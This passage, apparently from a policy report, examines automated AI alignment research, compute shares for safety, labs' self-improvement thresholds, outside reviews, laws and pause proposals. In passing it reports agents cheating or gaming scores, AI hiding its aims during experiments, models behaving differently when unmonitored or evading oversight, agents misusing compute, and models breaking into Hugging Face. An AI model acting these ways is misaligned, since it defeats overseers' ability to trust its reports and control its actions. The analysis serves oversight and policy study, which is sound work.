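One reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. In April, Wen and colleagues understood and verified the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them. But those methods were fairly simple, and each came with a score.

Other researchers have found checking much harder. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated and often raised the score in ways that missed the point of the task.

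Better records would help. In the August study, agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. This prevents an agent from inventing a better explanation afterwards, but a person still has to decide whether the method addresses the right problem.

Carlsmith gives a more ambitious reply, which divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In some research, the goal is to improve a number, such as PGR. Much of the rest is ordinary science. People test these ideas by experiment, and they have a good record of judging such work. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as working out which dangers matter most or whether an overall safety argument holds. People evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing, and they often still disagree.

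Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether a debate between two AIs helps people find the right answer to a hard question. They could also study models' internal workings to learn when to trust them. He is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build an expert-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances.

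Under this plan, researchers don't have to trust AI with the hardest questions at the start, but they still have to trust it later. They can test a debate method only on questions whose answers they know, and it might fail on the questions for which they need it. The disappointing result with Sonnet 4 shows that a method can fail this way even when both settings have a clear score. An AI hiding its aims could also behave well in the experiments, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this would corrupt the evidence.

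Starting with measurable problems also leaves out failures that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. Anthropic's researchers also used teams of agents in both of their experiments, and teams may cause problems of their own. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

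Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to help somewhat. Companies also want AI to do biology and business strategy, where results are hard to score, so they have good reason to invest in better ways of checking AI's work. But he warns that these methods could arrive too late, after AI has sped up capability research.

### How much AI labour would safety need?

The developer decides what its automated researchers work on. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for using the labour of frontier AI systems preferentially to make AI safer. At Anthropic, about 6% of research compute went to safety in the one week the company measured.

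If automation helps capability research more than safety research, safety will need a growing share just to keep the same balance. As a simple illustration, suppose that each kind of research produces results in proportion to its compute, multiplied by its gain from automation. A developer that starts with 6% for safety would then need these shares:

| Gain for capability research, relative to safety research | Share of compute needed for safety |
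| --- | --- |
| The same | 6% |
| 2 times as large | 11% |
| 5 times as large | 24% |
| 10 times as large | 39% |

Real research is less tidy than this calculation, and safety work often needs less compute. It also assumes that today's balance is good enough, which nobody has shown. Still, if the gains are very unequal, a developer would have to move a lot of compute to safety just to keep it from falling further behind.

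Extra compute may not be enough, because some experiments take a long time. Each attempt in the August study trained for about 30 minutes, so 150 attempts in a row would need about three days of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took three days, 150 in a row would take well over a year. Running them side by side would be faster, but the agents would learn less from earlier attempts. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

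Companies will probably pay for some safety research because customers don't want models that make up facts or follow instructions hidden in an email. They have less commercial reason to study failures that customers would never notice, such as a model behaving differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. Automation may also help least with these failures, because they tend to be the hardest to score.

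OpenAI admitted in September that it does not yet know how to get "all the way to aligned, full RSI" safely. It hopes its automated researcher will help solve this problem. But the same system could bring full RSI closer before anyone knows how to make it safe, and Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up. Carlsmith, who strongly supports automating alignment research, thinks developers will also have to hold back capability research to give safety work enough time. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough.

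## What limits have companies and governments set?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each described a level of automated AI research at which they promise stronger precautions. Each company judges for itself whether a model has reached that level, and each has reworded its rules since the start of 2025. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to disclose some of the risks, but none limits how much research a company may automate.

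### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the developer promises to take certain precautions once a model can do it. A company's safety framework is its published set of thresholds and precautions.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The company identifies how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, then tests new models for those abilities. Because a model could reach that level between tests, Google also sets a slightly lower "alert threshold" that prompts a closer look.

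Faster progress makes that margin less safe. Suppose the real threshold is a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and the company tests every four months. A model that scores 60 today could reach 80 by the next round, so the alert has to be at 60 or lower. If automated research doubles the pace, the alert has to drop to 40, or the company has to test every two months. Google says it may lower its alerts or test more often.

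Research ability is in one way easier to assess than weapons knowledge, where an attacker might get more out of a model than the company's testers did. Google doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does to speed up AI research, so it can also look at how much its own progress has accelerated.

### Three companies' thresholds

The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with published thresholds dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. These thresholds may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took its current form in July, and Google's framework in April.

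| Threshold | What triggers it | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent surpasses human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
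| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Full logs of AI development, security projects, alignment tests and a published Risk Report |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3, and a safety case before risky internal use |
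| Google, automation | The model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and a safety case before risky internal use |

The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against stronger attackers.

The same evidence would lead to different answers under these rules. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That is just short of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, which falls within the estimate's uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. The same speedup at OpenAI would be far below its fivefold threshold. Google might already have crossed its acceleration threshold, which has no number. Google's other threshold is also ambiguous, because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team.

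Anthropic's doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough.

In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown, for example if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI tools doubled it again. It reasons that a steady trend gives less cause to expect runaway progress. But AI would then be doing a large part of the research, and people would have as much trouble overseeing it as if overall progress had doubled, so the threshold is better suited to detecting an intelligence explosion than a gap in oversight.

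The companies also differ in what they require once a model reaches a threshold. At its Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google requires a safety case for outside release and for "high-risk" internal use, which includes automating AI research, but not for further training. Anthropic's own plan at the threshold doesn't include a halt.

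OpenAI's rule therefore looks the strictest, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out two weaknesses. OpenAI has never defined what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. And outside groups had evaluated GPT-5.5 in every risk category OpenAI tracks except self-improvement, with government institutes and private firms testing its biological and hacking abilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, similarly found that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

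Vague wording leaves room for disagreement about whether a model has crossed a limit. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had a lot of explaining to do if this didn't count. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Experts will probably find it even harder to agree on whether an agent surpasses a research scientist, because that is harder to see than a break-in.

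### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. The lower one was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress.

Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold for research. Its test is whether AI could replace the entire research staff, a much higher bar.

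Models below the new threshold still face some scrutiny, though the timing of the change invites suspicion. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The new policy also has a separate category for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, such as models that could influence how a company trains their successors. A model can fall into that category long before it could replace anyone. Anthropic concedes that earlier or more easily measured research thresholds might be sensible.

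The larger change was to what Anthropic promised. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

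Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving a model past the research threshold. If no competitor is close to building such a model, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. With a three-month lead, it might wait about three months at most. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until it matches those measures.

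Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

OpenAI made a similar exception earlier. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In 2026, Google moved partly in the other direction by adding a lower level for models whose situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google can't rule out serious loss of human control. Models that reach this level get regular risk assessments, which also cover internal use.

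### METR tests one company's argument

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could choose was "under 50%", so someone who meant 1% would have given the same answer as someone who meant 49%. That difference matters when a company claims that a risk is very low.

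Anthropic also followed up with the people whose answers implied more risk. This can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of the 16 people misread the question, so that two overstated the model's abilities and two understated them. Checking only the worrying answers would correct the overstatements but miss the understatements, making the model look safer than it would in an accurate survey.

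METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Evidence that a model can't replace a researcher therefore doesn't show that progress will stay slow. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic later supported this, since progress had nearly doubled without full automation.

The review seems to have had some effect, since METR published an updated version in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. But METR could do this work only because Anthropic gave it unpublished material. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the company has removed so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can also demand a review. thezvi noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report, although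 METR reviewed parts of that one too.

### What the law requires

A company can use a model for AI research for months before anyone outside can buy it, so a law that applies only at release may come too late. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses this most directly. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

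- publish a safety framework and follow it, and cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight;
- send the state's emergency-services office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't make the summaries on internal use public. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the leading companies pay some researchers.

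SB 53 mostly holds companies to rules that they write themselves. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The framework that a company must follow by law may not be its best-known one. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI also has a separate document for California and the EU. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

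New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. For the most capable models, signatories assess and reduce four kinds of severe risk, including loss of human control, both during development and after release.

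The AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market. Its preamble makes an exception for models that a company owns and uses only for internal processes, provided that these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether the exception covers an unreleased model that helps to train a commercial successor. A developer could argue that the research is internal, and a regulator could reply that the product wouldn't exist without it.

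Voluntary arrangements fill part of this gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents inside their companies. This pilot covered more companies than METR's later study of Anthropic, but any of the four could decline to take part next time.

As of September 2026, the US measures aimed specifically at AI self-improvement were still proposals. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that several serious safety bills were taking shape in Congress. California's legislature had passed two bills that would help create independent assessors and set standards for AI auditors, which could make other safety laws easier to enforce.

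### Proposals to track progress

OpenAI wants the federal government to track how close companies are to recursive self-improvement. In its June agenda, OpenAI (2026) proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate the most capable models and make this tracking a priority. In September, Lehane called for shared measures of progress as part of a mandatory national law. OpenAI argues that the public can't take part in decisions about AI without knowing how AI is driving research inside the companies.

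A duty to report is the easiest of the main proposals to carry out. METR has shown that a small team can get a useful estimate in eleven weeks, and researchers have already proposed a range of measures. Rivals would also have less to fear from reporting than from a duty to stop. But someone would still have to act on alarming numbers. According to *OpenAI Offers a New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would recommend precautions under OpenAI's plan but could not approve or block a release, and it is unclear what would happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous.

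OpenAI went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but hasn't specified the first limit or the evidence needed to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks the proposal sets no limits, despite its fancy wording.

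OpenAI would use perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. It would have to rely heavily on the other tests, because a limit based on perplexity alone would barely have distinguished GPT-4o from the much more capable o3.

An earlier proposal concentrates on what happens inside the company. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards for any developer whose agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

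- People thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its models.
- The company can detect agents that seriously misuse its compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
- It quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks from new abilities.
- It prevents outsiders and insiders from stealing the software that automates its research.

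A company could adopt all four without waiting for its rivals, and none requires a halt. The 2026 incidents suggest that the second is achievable but not yet dependable, since monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic missed serious events. The first may be the hardest to maintain, because people understand fewer of the details as agents do more of the work. It is also hard to verify. An inspector can test an alarm by setting it off, but needs much more time to find out whether a company's staff understand their training process.

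### Proposals to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. It said this would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop "under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). It also wanted clear rules for starting and ending a pause, and oversight that everyone could trust (eWeek, *Anthropic Warning*).

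OpenAI came closer to this position in September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). Lehane wrote that OpenAI should slow the growth of capabilities if it could not otherwise meet certain safety standards. He also wanted international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

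A joint pause would delay progress longer than a pause by the leading company alone. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for six months while its rivals continue at the same pace, they catch up after three months and are three months ahead when it resumes. The world gains at most three months from that pause, compared with six from a joint one.

To trust a joint pause, each company needs to know that the others have stopped. Scientific American notes that the vast computing infrastructure behind frontier AI complicates this. Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps, but inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Automated research makes that harder to tell because much of it is running a finished model, which can look like serving customers from the outside. An agreement that covered only the newest model would also achieve little if companies moved that model's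 compute to other research, as OpenAI largely did in August.

Rivalry with China makes the problem worse. The Council on Foreign Relations compared Anthropic's plan to an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race can't slow down. Its main concern is reasonable, because Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improvement and neither country can check what the other's companies do with their chips. Its argument is weaker where it expects self-improving AI to develop new models instantaneously, since experiments and training runs still take time.

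In July, Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would set AI standards and, as an incentive, share the technology with countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Smaller countries might join for the access. China has strong models of its own, so the offer gives it much less reason to accept limits, especially under American leadership.

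### Self-interest and politics

Critics suspect that the companies' warnings serve their own interests. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in Anthropic's June paper alongside "a lot of very sincere beliefs". A company may believe its product is dangerous and also benefit when investors hear how powerful it is.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a way to test whether a company sincerely wants a slowdown (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the company has the best model, it should stop using that model for frontier AI research while letting everyone else use it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. His proposal would still prevent the leader from pulling further ahead, and he is right that Anthropic asks for a slowdown while using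 its own top model to go faster. Anthropic answers that stopping alone would mainly help less careful rivals. Any company in the race could say the same, so we can learn little from it about which of them would really stop.

OpenAI's federal plan would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, so it would do little to burden small competitors. OpenAI has also endorsed state bills it had previously declined to support. But it wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks, and the agency enforcing that law couldn't block a model. If the federal law were weaker than SB 53, companies would have fewer duties than they do now.

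President Donald Trump's position makes a strong federal law unlikely for now. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's dangers need careful management. A reporting duty might fit that position, but a binding power to halt development almost certainly wouldn't. An international agreement would be hard to reach without American support.

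The states may therefore matter more than Congress for now. Lehane hopes states will adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into national law, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". California can regulate the leading American developers because they do business there, but it can't negotiate a joint slowdown with China.
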